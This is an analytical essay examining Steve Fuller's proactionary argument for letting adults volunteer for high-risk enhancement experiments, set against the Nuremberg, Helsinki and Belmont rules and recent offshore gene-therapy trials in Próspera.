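# Steve Fuller on volunteering for risky experiments and the ethics of research participation

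## Fuller, the proactionary principle and the rules on human experiments

Steve Fuller is a philosopher and sociologist who argues that competent adults should be free, and encouraged, to take part in scientific experiments that today's ethics committees would reject as too dangerous. These committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, must approve research on people before it starts. Fuller is chiefly concerned with enhancement research, which aims to improve healthy people's capacities rather than treat disease. He bases his argument on a general principle about risk, the proactionary principle, and it conflicts with rules developed since 1947.

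Fuller trained in the history and philosophy of science and, according to an Anthem Press author profile, is best known for foundational work in social epistemology. The University of Warwick, where he has been a professor since 1999, describes the field as applying the humanities and social sciences to philosophical and policy questions about the production of knowledge. Between 2011 and 2014 Fuller published three books under the heading "Humanity 2.0", about what human beings might become. He wrote the third, *The Proactionary Imperative: A Foundation for Transhumanism* (2014), with Veronika Lipinska of Warwick's law department. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using science and technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits.

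### The rules on human experiments

The moral question behind all research on people is when it is acceptable to expose some individuals to risk for the potential benefit of others, according to *The Ethics of Clinical Research* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Modern answers start with *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, a set of standards for judging the physicians and scientists who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps.

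The first of the Code's ten points makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and gives everyone who starts or directs the experiment a personal duty to check the quality of that consent. The fifth forbids experiments when there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, with a hesitant exception ("perhaps") for those in which the physicians also serve as subjects. This is a risk ceiling, a limit on the danger a research subject may face even with informed consent. Under the sixth, the risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. The subject may stop the experiment if continuing seems impossible, and the scientist in charge must be ready to stop it if injury or death looks likely.

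The World Medical Association, an international body of physicians, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last amended it in October 2024. The *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) never allows the search for knowledge to take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. Researchers are always responsible for protecting participants, "even though they have given consent". The importance of the objective must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants. For competent adults, the 2024 text has no equivalent of Nuremberg's flat ban on experiments expected to cause death or disabling injury, but it bars researchers from starting unless they are confident that they have assessed the risks adequately and can manage them satisfactorily. In practice, this requirement probably also limits the permitted risk, because it is hard to be confident of managing a danger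 of unknown size.

In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 created a commission to identify the principles behind such rules. Its Belmont Report, published in 1979, sets out three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons includes leaving autonomous people's actions alone "unless they are clearly detrimental to others", which, taken alone, would allow most of what Fuller wants. Beneficence supports more restriction, since it obliges researchers to do no harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commissioners had in mind cases like the Tuskegee study, in which researchers kept effective treatment from disadvantaged rural black men in order to watch the course of untreated syphilis.

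The American framework already has a narrow opening for the determined volunteer, in the Belmont Report. When research carries a significant risk of serious impairment, the commissioners wanted committees to be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification. Usually that would be a likely benefit to the subject, but "in some rare cases" it could be "the manifest voluntariness of the participation". Fuller wants, in effect, to make voluntariness a normal justification for such risks.

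Ethics committees apply these principles to actual proposals. The Declaration of Helsinki requires a committee to be independent of the researcher and sponsor and to include at least one member of the general public. The committee may recommend changes to a study under way, suspend it or withdraw its approval. American review boards already existed in 1979, when the Belmont commissioners were writing for board members. *Science Is the Thing* (2025), a critique of the boards, nevertheless traces them to the Common Rule, a regulation that several federal agencies first adopted in 1991.

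All of these texts depend on informed consent, meaning agreement to take part in research, given freely by a competent person who understands its purpose and risks. The Belmont commissioners divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Consent is not voluntary if it is obtained by threat or by an excessive or improper reward, which the commissioners called undue influence. For information, they suggested the standard of "the reasonable volunteer". This person does not need the procedure for their own care and may know that nobody fully understands it, so they need more information than an ordinary patient before deciding whether to help.

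### Precaution and Max More's alternative

Fuller reads these rules as one instance of a wider attitude to risk, best known from environmental policy as the precautionary principle. The principle holds that an uncertain prospect of serious harm is reason enough to restrain an action or innovation. Its wording varies a good deal. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which is popular with campaigners, drops the condition that the harm be serious or irreversible and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

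The philosopher and transhumanist Max More devised the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle after a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. It treats risk first as an opportunity and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. More's own text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), is more careful than this summary. It lists ten component principles, though More gives the number as nine. Among other things, decision makers should use explicit forecasts, count the opportunities lost by giving up a technology, and treat natural and technological risks alike. They should consider restrictions only where a possible harm has "both significant probability and severity", keep those restrictions proportionate, and review the decision later.

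More objects that people who apply precaution imagine the worst case for acting while assuming that not acting does no harm. Regulation can itself damage health, for instance by lowering living standards. More prefers compensation and remediation to prohibition, much as the common law makes people liable for foreseeable injuries instead of forbidding the activity in advance. More's examples are chlorine, pesticides, genetically modified crops and X-rays. More does not mention research subjects, and the argument does not rely on informed consent.

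### What Fuller changes

Readers usually take More's principle to be a libertarian one, under which innovators should be free from state interference. Fuller keeps More's attitude to risk but gives the state a role. In an essay also called *The Proactionary Principle*, which the Breakthrough Institute reprinted, he argues that welfare policymakers put protecting people before promoting them, so that minimising risk can become an end in itself. He would reverse these priorities. He set out his political argument in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), a shorter version of which appeared in a handbook from a British centre-left think tank. Reviewing Fuller and Lipinska's book for the journal *Sociology*, David and Meredith distinguish the pair from transhumanists who rely on markets, and describe their aim as a "proactionary left".

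In *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, an interview with the Breakthrough Institute, Fuller also said that the proactionary principle should be the overarching rule for innovation, with precaution as a side constraint. Anyone who wanted precaution in a specific case would have to argue for it. Fuller called this roughly the opposite of European Union law. His reason was that laboratory experiments, simulations and even clinical trials give only a map of what might happen and cannot replace what people learn by intervening directly in the real setting.

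Fuller also goes beyond More, who defends the freedom to innovate. Fuller (2018), in *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as a (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation*, treats innovation as "something obligated" rather than just permitted, and would widen the legal idea of negligence to include failing to promote people's innovative capacity. A libertarian could accept all of More's text and still reject this, because an obligation to innovate would also apply to people who don't want to.

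### Are the two principles really opposites?

Fuller had described precautionary policymakers as trying to prevent the worst outcomes and proactionary ones as promoting the best opportunities. J. Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle, then both at the University of North Texas, doubted that this contrast holds up in policymaking. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) observed that decision theorists call the first strategy maximin and the second maximax. Maximin means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and maximax means choosing the action whose best outcome is best.

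If an experiment will either double a volunteer's memory or kill the volunteer, maximin favours staying at home and maximax favours enrolling. Neither rule uses probabilities, so each gives the same answer whether the chance of death is one in two or one in a million. It is hard to imagine a regulator working like that, and in his text More calls for measures in proportion to both probability and magnitude.

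Holbrook and Briggle place the precautionary and proactionary principles on a line running from complete knowledge before acting to no knowledge before acting. Only caricatures of the principles sit at the two ends, since nobody serious wants to release unknown chemicals untested or to halt all industry. The European Commission, for example, qualifies precaution with proportionality, cost-benefit analysis and continued monitoring of the science. Holbrook and Briggle add that either principle can serve either side. In a dispute over hydraulic fracturing, an environmentalist whose worst outcome is pollution and a venture capitalist whose worst outcome is a poor return can both call themselves precautionary. Holbrook and Briggle would replace the argument over the burden of proof with one over the "burden of risk": who has to turn an unknown danger into a measured one, who bears which potential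 harms, and who will mitigate them. Stirling (2016) similarly complains that critics of precaution often pay little attention to the form it takes in a given setting.

Fuller and Lipinska answered by email in March 2013, and the four published the correspondence as *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (2013). Lipinska objected that a principle which only sets how much people should find out is no longer a principle, and that precaution includes a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Holbrook replied that the aim was to undermine it as a principle. He argued that principles should guide judgement, and that they become dangerous when officials use them as decision procedures. Fuller then shifted the dispute to what human beings are for, asking whether we are "animals suffering from too big brains", who should accept our place in nature, or "deities in need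 of more resources". Briggle was happy to discuss this, provided nobody used a principle to end the discussion.

Fuller's better argument in the exchange is more modest and comes from the law. Judges rarely apply one principle alone. They weigh principles against each other, and they differ in which one they put first. A court could presume that fracking is bad until its supporters show minimal damage, or that it is good until its opponents show probable damage. Two judges who agree on every fact can still reach different verdicts when the facts are inconclusive. Holbrook and Briggle show convincingly that sensible people on both sides will gather evidence and weigh it, but not that the starting presumption makes no difference. It matters most where evidence is thin, as it usually is in a first experiment on a human being.

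By 2018 Fuller acknowledged that the precautionary and proactionary principles had developed in relation to each other, so much that some scholars questioned whether they were opposites. He would still treat them as opposites "for purposes of normative clarity". That is a reason to distinguish them sharply in debate, but it doesn't show that they produce different decisions. Fuller also argued that precaution itself causes harm and leaves no one blameless, but Holbrook and Briggle had already accepted this when they asked policymakers to weigh the risks of inaction.

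### One volunteer, one experiment

In fracking, the company collects the profit while other people live with the risk to their groundwater, and nobody can obtain informed consent from everyone who might be affected. Much of the appeal of precaution comes from cases like this. In an experiment on a competent adult, the researchers can and must ask the person at risk for consent, so the strongest reason for precaution, protecting people who have no say, mostly doesn't apply. Fuller's principle therefore looks better suited to such experiments than to technology policy, for which More designed it.

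The remaining disagreement is about who decides. Under the existing codes, researchers must show both that the danger is justified and that the volunteer has understood it. In a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Fuller complains that research codes still "dwell in the shadow of the Nuremberg Trials". He proposes to presume that individuals can set their own level of risk until someone proves otherwise, even where death is much more likely than most people would tolerate. If nobody can estimate the death rate in a proposed trial, a committee following the Helsinki text should refuse it, because the investigators cannot be confident of managing the danger. A committee following Fuller would have to admit the volunteer unless it could show that the volunteer was incompetent, or perhaps that others would be harmed. Holbrook and Briggle's distinction between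 less knowledge and more does not capture this difference, because both committees could have read the same animal data and still disagree about whose judgement counts when the risk is unknown.

Uncertainty is also a problem for Fuller because informed consent requires information. The Nuremberg Code requires researchers to tell subjects about all hazards they can reasonably expect, and to build on animal results and knowledge of the problem under study. This is precaution in Holbrook and Briggle's sense because it turns an unknown danger into a measured one, and here it supports the volunteer's freedom to choose. Fuller's volunteers would hear that their chances of survival are very uncertain and could agree anyway. That seems a fair answer when the uncertainty cannot be reduced, and the "reasonable volunteer" of the Belmont Report could accept it. But the answer is much weaker when another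 six months of animal work would have resolved the uncertainty.

Fuller's programme could also affect people who have not consented to it. The Belmont commissioners noted that the risks of research can fall on subjects' families and on society. After Facebook manipulated the news feeds of 700,000 users to study their emotions, Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that the problem was mainly rhetorical, and guessed that most users would have welcomed the research if the company had clearly promised them the findings. According to a review excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, the programme in *The Proactionary Imperative* would need "mass surveillance and experimentation". People included in research on that scale without being asked are in much the same position as the neighbours of a gas well, and the case for precaution still applies to them.

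## Do research-ethics rules hold science back?

If the present rules cost society little, a person could trust volunteers completely and still see no reason to change anything. Fuller thinks the rules cost a great deal. He made the case piecemeal, in three essays and an interview, and it has four premises:

1. Today's ethics committees would object to, or forbid, much of the path-breaking research that scientists did on people and other mammals before about 1980. Fuller argues this in *The Proactionary Principle*.
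2. Laboratory work, simulations and ordinary clinical trials cannot replace what people learn from direct intervention, as he told the Breakthrough Institute.
3. Harm from research that nobody does counts as much as harm from research that somebody does, and failing to innovate can be a kind of negligence. This comes from the 2018 essay by Fuller on innovation policy. His examples there include genetically modified organisms and carbon emissions, so applying it to human trials takes an extra step.
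4. The strict standard of informed consent survives from the Nuremberg trials, and institutions' insurance costs are the only obvious reason to keep it. Fuller wrote this in his 2017 essay for the IEET.

### Would a committee refuse the old experiments?

Fuller says the older research would "probably face serious objections", or worse. This is plausible, though he names no experiments in the essay. But refusing a study slows science only if the researchers had no acceptable way to learn the same thing, and Fuller doesn't argue that they had none. Some of the old studies also deserved to be stopped. The Tuskegee study, for example, was conducted before 1980, and a ban on studies like it counts in favor of the rules.

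Fuller also calls the review boards precautionary. Barke (2005), in *Balancing Uncertain Risks and Benefits in Human Subjects Research*, concludes that American boards tacitly apply a version of the precautionary principle to risk, which is half of their job. Researchers must justify any danger to subjects, and the board acts before anyone has proved that harm will occur. A board also risks harm to itself, such as a lawsuit, bad publicity or the loss of federal funding, so Barke expects it to follow the maximin rule.

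Boards treat scientific merit differently. Barke describes a tacit "sanguinity principle", under which members accept uncertainty about results as a normal and even desirable part of science. The federal regulation also favors research. Under it, boards are to ignore the long-range effects of applying the new knowledge when they count risks, but there is no such limit when they count benefits. A board may therefore credit an enhancement trial with benefits decades away, but may not hold equally distant harms against it. This differs considerably from Fuller's account.

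Barke gives Fuller some support, calling the review process unbalanced because boards have detailed principles for judging risk but no similar framework for judging benefit. At national workshops, board members reported that when a risk is uncertain, they often end up asking whether they would let a sister, father or child take part. The answer depends on the board member's tolerance for risk rather than the volunteer's. However, Barke was writing mainly about non-clinical research, such as social and behavioural studies, and boards may well be more cautious with a gene therapy.

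The figures Barke collected suggest that review boards mostly ask for changes to proposals rather than reject them. A 1998 report covered 491 boards, which had carried out about 284,000 reviews in a year. Boards rejected few proposals outright, and some boards passed 90 per cent of proposals by an exempt or expedited route. One study found that fewer than a fifth of proposals went through as submitted, and the most common problem was overly technical language in the consent form. However, 37 per cent of boards had suspended or ended research they had already approved.

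A low rejection rate doesn't refute Fuller, though. Most researchers know roughly what a board will accept, and those who expect a refusal probably never apply, so the experiments that interest Fuller would be missing from these figures.

### Learning from direct intervention

In the 2017 essay, Fuller observed that much enhancement research uses animals or computer models, and that the big step forward will come from monitoring people who use the treatments. His point has considerable merit. For instance, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson took a gene therapy for follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. He pointed to a 30 per cent longer lifespan in mice, but Fortune (2023) noted that nobody had yet studied the benefits in healthy people. More mouse studies would not settle whether healthy people benefit.

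Fuller went further when he told the Breakthrough Institute that the usual experiments, simulations and trials are "merely embodied speculation backed by the power of the state", because enhancement combines many variables that scientists normally study apart. But this argument also undermines his case for volunteering, since a volunteer in a dangerous experiment is a subject in a clinical trial, or something very like one. If trials produce only speculation, so will that experiment. His argument instead supports selling enhancements early and monitoring the people who buy them, which is a different proposal and doesn't require volunteers.

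How much researchers learn from a trial also depends on the number of subjects. Unlimited Bio, a longevity company that tests gene therapies in Honduras, defends very small trials by arguing that a handful of people is enough to detect the effect of a potent treatment. It is looking for changes of roughly 20 to 50 per cent or more in key bodily measures. The argument is reasonable for benefits of that size, but the company conceded in January 2026 that 10 to 15 subjects cannot settle long-term safety. Even if 15 people take a treatment and none suffers serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as 18 per cent, because at that level of risk all 15 would escape harm about one time in twenty.

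### The cost of research that nobody does

Fuller argues that the harm a ban prevents and the harm it causes by blocking a discovery are "equally speculative", because showing either one requires comparing the actual world with one that never existed. He suspects that people take prevented harm more seriously because someone visibly acted to prevent it, and he thinks negligence law tries to correct this bias.

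Committees should count forgone research, and Fuller is right that little in the present system makes them do it. But the benefits lost by forgoing a trial can be far harder to estimate than its risks, even though both estimates depend on a counterfactual. Toxicologists can often use data from animals and similar drugs to estimate, with wide error bars, the chance that a dose will kill someone. They have much less to go on when estimating the chance that one trial will produce a discovery that would otherwise have come later.

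Negligence is an awkward model too, because a court normally asks whether the defendant owed a duty to the injured person. A committee that turns down a trial has no identifiable victim, only future people who might have benefited. In 1969 the philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barke quotes, took nearly the opposite view to Fuller's, arguing that "a slower progress in the conquest of disease would not threaten society", whereas the erosion of its moral values would, though this is easier to accept for people who don't have the disease.

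In an invented example, a trial exposes each of 100 volunteers to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and has a 10 per cent chance of bringing forward by one month a treatment that saves 5,000 lives a year.

- Expected deaths among the volunteers: 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1
- Expected lives saved: 10% × 5,000/12 ≈ 42

On these figures, a committee that refuses the trial prevents 0.1 deaths on average and forgoes saving 42 lives. Even if each volunteer's risk of death were a hundred times higher, at 1 in 10, the trial would kill ten people on average and still save more than it killed. The argument depends mainly on the 10 per cent chance of gaining a month, which nobody can look up. At the original risk, the trial breaks even when that chance is about 1 in 4,200. If a safer design would have given the same answer just as soon, the trial gains no time and any deaths are needless. The calculation would also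 be the same if the hundred people were conscripts, so it cannot be the whole of Fuller's case, which depends on their agreement.

Enhancement research has no figure comparable to the 5,000. Doctors can count the people who die of a disease each year, but nobody dies of having an ordinary memory, and there is no agreed way to weigh better memories against a death. Unlimited Bio offers a substitute figure. It points out that more than 120,000 people die from age-related causes each day, and argues that excessive caution may therefore be unethical. This is very close to Fuller's argument. But a número that large would justify almost any trial, because even a one-in-a-million chance of ending all those deaths a day sooner would outweigh the 0.1 deaths in the example. The company also says that its treatment is not a proven way to extend life, so it cannot use the 120,000 figure to justify its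 own trial.

Rick Searle reviewed *The Proactionary Imperative* on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, in *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*. Searle complains that Fuller seems to assume that looser rules will speed up medicine, without recognising that this needs proof. If weak rules were enough, Searle adds, Soviet and Chinese medicine should have led the world, or come close. The complaint is logically sound, but the historical comparison is weak because those countries also differed from the West in money, politics and openness. Fuller could reply that loose rules help only where the science is already good. A fairer test would follow similar laboratories before and after a change in the rules.

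Those countries differed from the West in money, politics and openness as well as in research rules. Fuller could also reply that loose rules help only where the science is already good. A fairer test would follow similar laboratories before and after a change in the rules.

Barke found a surprising lack of systematic data on how American boards behave, and thought their total effect was hard to estimate. In one study, 55 per cent of board members but only 37 per cent of investigators believed that review improved the science. Researchers should at least be able to measure the delay a board causes, by timing the same protocol at several hospitals. The harm it prevents is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the injuries that a trial would have caused if it had run.

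Complaints about cost also tend to lump ethics review together with drug approval. In Fight Aging!'s *A Shabby Pop-Sci Article on the Minicircle Trial of Follistatin Gene Therapy*, a participant in an offshore trial objects that a prototype gene therapy costs a few thousand dollars to assemble but tens of millions to bring to a first human trial. Ethics review presumably accounts for only a small part of that difference.

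### Nuremberg, insurance and consent

Fuller claims that universities and other institutes would face higher insurance premiums if they let people volunteer for riskier enhancement research. Institutions do protect themselves, and Barke considers this an important function of the boards. But Barke also lists penalties for breaking the federal rules that can apply even when no subject is seriously harmed, up to the suspension of all an institution's federally supported research. Cheaper insurance would not remove those penalties. Insurers also charge more when they expect to pay for more injuries, so a high premium partly reflects the harm they expect subjects to suffer.

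Fuller also conflates the standard of consent with the risk ceiling. Many of his volunteers could presumably meet a high standard of consent, but the ceiling still excludes them because it lets a committee refuse people who fully understand the danger. Fuller could accept even the strictest standard of consent, and doing so would strengthen his case against the ceiling.

He made a related complaint about a trial at UPMC Presbyterian Hospital in Pittsburgh. Doctors there planned to put ten gunshot and stabbing victims into suspended animation without their consent, by replacing their blood with cold saline to slow their cells' activity. In IAI's *Suspended Ethics?*, Fuller said the case showed how highly society values longer life, since doctors may violate research-ethics codes for someone on the verge of death. He thought it also showed how restrictive the codes are, since people apparently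 have to be that close to death before they can join a risky experiment.

These patients were not volunteers, so the trial is poor evidence about what volunteers should be free to do. It may also have complied with the codes, since the Declaration of Helsinki allows research on unconscious patients without consent, under certain conditions, when the study cannot wait and a committee has approved it. A committee that compares expected harms will treat someone bleeding to death differently from a healthy volunteer, because the patient has little to lose from an untested procedure and the volunteer may have decades of life to lose. Still, if choice is what matters, it is odd to exclude willing adults from risky research while enrolling patients who cannot be asked.

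### From research ships to Próspera

In 2013 Fuller discussed seasteading as a way around ethics committees. Ships with laboratories and living quarters would float just outside the territorial waters of advanced nations, starting with the United States. Vetted people would sign private contracts to run or join experiments that mainstream institutions would normally reject as too risky. In *The Proactionary Principle* he wrote that the project would live up to its scientific aspirations only if all the outcomes, "however good or bad", went into the public domain. This condition is important because volunteers take the risk so that others can learn, and if a company hides a failure, the next company may repeat it on new volunteers.

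The nearest equivalent today is on land, in Próspera, a charter city on the Honduran island of Roatán. Fattorini's *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* (2025) says the city advertises its "flexible" regulation to medical developers. The Honduran Supreme Court has declared the regime behind such zones unconstitutional, and Sarmiento's *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (2026) reported in September that the National Anti-Corruption Council wanted talks about their future. Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) describes the zones as legally void. Próspera is still operating and is pursuing a US$10.7 billion arbitration claim against Honduras, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026).

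Minicircle, a company from Austin, Texas, ran a follistatin trial on Roatán that fails Fuller's condition. A copy of the registry entry, Syfrah's *NCT06411366* (2024), lists 43 participants in a single group, with no control group, and dates from August 2022 to August 2023. The company submitted the trial to the registry only in May 2024, eight months after it ended, and the entry contains no results. The participant who wrote for Fight Aging! had signed a non-disclosure agreement and could not share even personal results in public until Minicircle published.

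Unlimited Bio is testing follistatin together with VEGF, a protein that makes blood vessels grow. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, subjects must hold residency or e-residency in Próspera, an arrangement close to the private contracts that Fuller imagined. But the company says that an institutional review board oversees the trial. If so, the trial is still subject to an ethics committee, although a board in Próspera may be more permissive than one in Boston. Offshore companies more clearly avoid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for another Minicircle trial, *Safety and Efficacy of Injectable Klotho Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans*, specifies a site outside FDA jurisdiction. These trials therefore test Fuller's complaint about ethics committees only indirectly. They don't yet resolve the issue Searle raised either, because, Fattorini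 reports, nobody knows whether such companies can gather data that regulators would accept.

A newer Minicircle trial comes closer to Fuller's condition. It combines follistatin with klotho, a protein linked to ageing, in 30 healthy adults aged 50 to 80. According to Syfrah's *NCT07285629* (2025), it began in December 2025, with sites in Austin and Roatán, and was due to finish in June 2026. The company promises to put anonymised data on each participant, including reports of side effects, in an open online repository, but only when it publishes the corresponding results. It can therefore withhold the data without breaking its promise if it doesn't publish, and a company has least reason to publish the bad outcomes that Fuller wanted made public.

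Flook (2026) reports in *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* that Minicircle has opened a waiting list for klotho therapy at clinics in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama, before any rigorous trial. Christopher Gyngell, a biomedical ethicist at the University of Melbourne, warned that serious side effects might take five years to appear. In both of Minicircle's follistatin trials, the main safety measure stops at three months.

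## Why people should volunteer, and how much risk they may accept

People who are allowed to join a dangerous experiment still need a reason to do so. In an undated essay for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, Fuller discussed three possible reasons: a duty to repay earlier research subjects, a right to participate in science, and the self-transcendence that people have sometimes found in war. These reasons support very different levels of risk. The main defenders of the duty say it depends on how burdensome participation is, and people who have a right to participate need not use it. Only the appeal to self-transcendence clearly extends to experiments that may well kill the subject.

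### A duty to repay earlier subjects

Fuller credits the duty to volunteer for research to Richard Titmuss, a British theorist of the welfare state who published *The Gift Relationship* in 1970. According to Fuller, Titmuss argued by analogy with blood donation that citizens should serve as research subjects because they have benefited from experiments on others and will continue to benefit, even if the experiment they join does not help them.

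The analogy with blood donation seems to be largely Fuller's extension of Titmuss. The New Press' page for *The Gift Relationship* contrasts Britain's voluntary blood donors with an American supply run mostly for profit. Titmuss's daughter, writing for openDemocracy, calls this comparison the core of the book. Voo, in *The social rationale of the gift relationship*, reads the book as setting out a national blood policy that reconciles liberty with social justice. If Titmuss also wrote about research subjects, they were a side issue. The analogy is also weak on risk, since a healthy donor soon replaces a pint of blood.

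In *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, the bioethicist John Harris (2005) argues that people have a duty to take part in research. He reasons that people should prevent serious harm when they reasonably can, and that medical research prevents a great deal of it. He also appeals to fairness. Nearly everyone alive has benefited from vaccines and other results of past research, so those who take the benefits and contribute nothing are free riders. Harris compares taking part in research with jury service, which British citizens must perform. He concludes that compulsory participation could be justifiable in principle, though he doesn't recommend it.

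In *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*, Iain Brassington objected to this reasoning, among other things because people already pay for medical research through taxes and insurance. Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, replied that money alone may not produce enough subjects. Beachgoers who have paid for a lifeguard must still help a drowning swimmer if the lifeguard has wandered off. This is a good answer to the claim that paying is always enough, but the beachgoers can see who is drowning, while a research subject rarely knows whether the study will save anyone. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* accepts that research is an important social good but argues for a looser obligation, which leaves people some choice about when and how to help. This seems closer to the truth, since someone who gives blood and money but stays out of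 drug trials is hardly a free rider.

Dale Carrico, a critic of technological enthusiasts, responded to a news summary of Harris's paper. Carrico (2005), in *Experimental Subjects in the Next Revolution*, made three objections:

- People whom researchers have abused have not benefited from research in the way that others have.
- Vaccination, seat belts and jury service cost people little freedom and bring them some benefit, whereas risky research could cost a subject far more than it returns.
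- In practice, the duty might oblige people to take risks so that companies can profit sooner.

Harris partly answers the last objection in the full paper. He writes that the duty is "not a duty to enable industry to profit", and he requires some sharing of benefits. He also lists military service among the burdens that states impose, which is a much better precedent for serious risk than seat belts. But Carrico's point about the burden on participants still stands, and Harris largely accepts it. When the risks are significant, he thinks conscription would almost certainly be unfair to whoever was picked. He leaves open whether individuals might still have a moral duty to volunteer, and mentions Barry Marshall, who swallowed bacteria to test whether they caused stomach ulcers.

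Chan and Harris say more explicitly that the duty must be proportional to the risks and burdens of carrying it out. A bystander who can't swim need not jump in after a drowning person, and may help in some other way. By that test, few people could have a duty to join a trial that might well kill them. The argument from rescue is weaker still for enhancement research, because a healthy person with an ordinary memory doesn't need rescuing.

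### From a duty to a right

Fuller gives two reasons why the duty has lost its appeal. The Nazis used it to punish people they considered undesirable. More recently, private companies have taken over much of science, so if a state required people to join drug trials, the most likely beneficiary would be a multinational pharmaceutical firm. He therefore prefers a right to participate in science, an idea he credits to Sarah Chan.

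This is the same Chan who defended the duty with Harris in 2008. According to a notice from PSNS, a local science society, Chan asked in a later lecture whether people have a right to refuse trials, an obligation to join them, "or even the right to ask to join". A right to ask is much weaker than a right to take part, since the researchers can still say no.

In Fuller's more ambitious version, prospective subjects would organise themselves and lobby researchers about their own concerns, and scientists might lose final control of the research agenda in return for steady public support. He and Lipinska propose "hedgenetics" for this purpose, in which people who share genetic traits would collectively own the value of those genes and be responsible for it.

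Fuller's argument about risk requires a right to participate only in the sense that nobody may stop a willing adult from joining a trial that researchers have offered. A right that obliged researchers to enrol anyone who applies would be hard to defend, because trials have limited places and researchers often need to exclude people for scientific reasons. Including a person with heart disease, for example, might make the results of a gene therapy trial impossible to interpret.

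A right also does not stop the drug company from profiting. It lets people refuse to help, but they can also refuse under a moral duty that nobody enforces. Fuller's worry about privatised science is therefore a good argument against compulsion but a weaker one against the duty itself, particularly if companies have to share the benefits, as Harris proposes.

### A substitute for war

Fuller draws on the American philosopher and psychologist William James to explain what could motivate people to face serious danger. In his 1906 lecture "The Moral Equivalent of War", James looked forward to the end of warfare but thought something valuable would be lost with it, because war gives people a reason to serve an end beyond their own survival. Fuller thinks science can give them that reason instead. Scientific claims are universal in scope, so a discovery may affect everyone's life, and each person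 can have a stake in the work.

James himself proposed conscripting young men for several years of hard labour in mines, on fishing fleets and on road gangs, in what he called an army enlisted against nature. Some of this work was dangerous, but James wanted it to build discipline and hardihood, and the danger was incidental. Fuller replaces the conscripts with volunteers, which is an improvement, but he also replaces hard labour with a real risk of death, which James's proposal does little to justify.

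Fuller also weakens his own case. He cites Richard Nixon's "war on cancer" as an example of science inspiring a long national effort, but concedes that an equally well-funded war on poverty could arguably have done much more for the human condition. If so, people who want to give their lives to something larger may have better options than volunteering for research.

He returned to the theme in June 2020 in *Dawn of the Transhuman Era*, a FUTURES Podcast interview about his book *Nietzschean Meditations*. He accused some transhumanists of narcissism for always predicting that breakthroughs will arrive just within their own lifetimes. He said they should tell people plainly that the research is risky, and take the risks themselves. He added that there might be "a lot of carnage along the way" and that the benefits might go only to later generations. This appeal is more honest than most advertising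 for longevity treatments, and a volunteer who accepted it would at least not expect a cure.

But Fuller also said that science once involved much "self-sacrifice and sacrificing of others", and that "we need to recover that kind of spirit". He presumably meant the self-sacrifice. The two are morally very different, and his case depends on distinguishing them. At Nuremberg, Karl Brandt, one of the Nazi doctors on trial, asked whether anyone could get worthwhile results "without a definite toll of lives". Barker (2017) observes that the court convicted Brandt less for the deaths than for experimenting on people who had not consented. That supports Fuller's emphasis on choice, but it also means that the achievements of past science cannot excuse sacrificing people who had no choice.

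### Soldiers, volunteers and suicide

In his 2017 essay for the IEET, Fuller argues that society should lift its taboos on suicide so that people who learn that their survival is very uncertain may still take part in an experiment, with limited liability for the institution. He presumes that individuals can set their own level of risk. People who volunteer for military service know they may have to give up their lives, and he thinks someone who joins a potentially fatal experiment acts in much the same spirit, so the choice should carry no stigma. He suggests that this "route to suicide" could even become a legitimate lifestyle choice, and a popular one if medicine learns to reverse death.

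The argument rests mainly on the presumption that adults may set their own level of risk. If that is right, they may join the experiment whether or not it resembles a war. The comparison with soldiers is meant to show something else, that accepting a high risk of death can be admirable and that a state can decently organise it. The comparison succeeds, because hardly anyone thinks a soldier does wrong by volunteering for a dangerous rescue.

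However, people's admiration for soldiers depends on conditions that Fuller leaves out. They honour soldiers partly because they seem necessary to the cause, and they think much less of a general who sends soldiers to die in a pointless attack. A commander must also look for a way to reach the objective with fewer casualties. In research, the same conditions would require an important question, a sound design and no safer way to get the answer, which is close to what ethics committees already demand. An enhancement trial could meet these conditions, but the volunteer's courage alone would not be enough to justify it.

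Research subjects are better off than soldiers in one respect, because the Nuremberg Code allows them to stop during an experiment, while soldiers normally can't leave in the middle of a battle. But this freedom is worth much less after a subject has been injected with an irreversible gene therapy.

The step from soldiers to suicide is the weakest part of the essay. Two people might enrol in a trial with an even chance of death. One hopes to survive and would gladly switch to a safer version. The other enrols because of the danger and would be disappointed if the researchers removed it. Only the second is seeking death. Fuller points out that dangerous experiments need not end in death, just as suicide attempts often don't. But unlike someone who survives a suicide attempt, a volunteer who survives an experiment hasn't failed to do what they set out to do.

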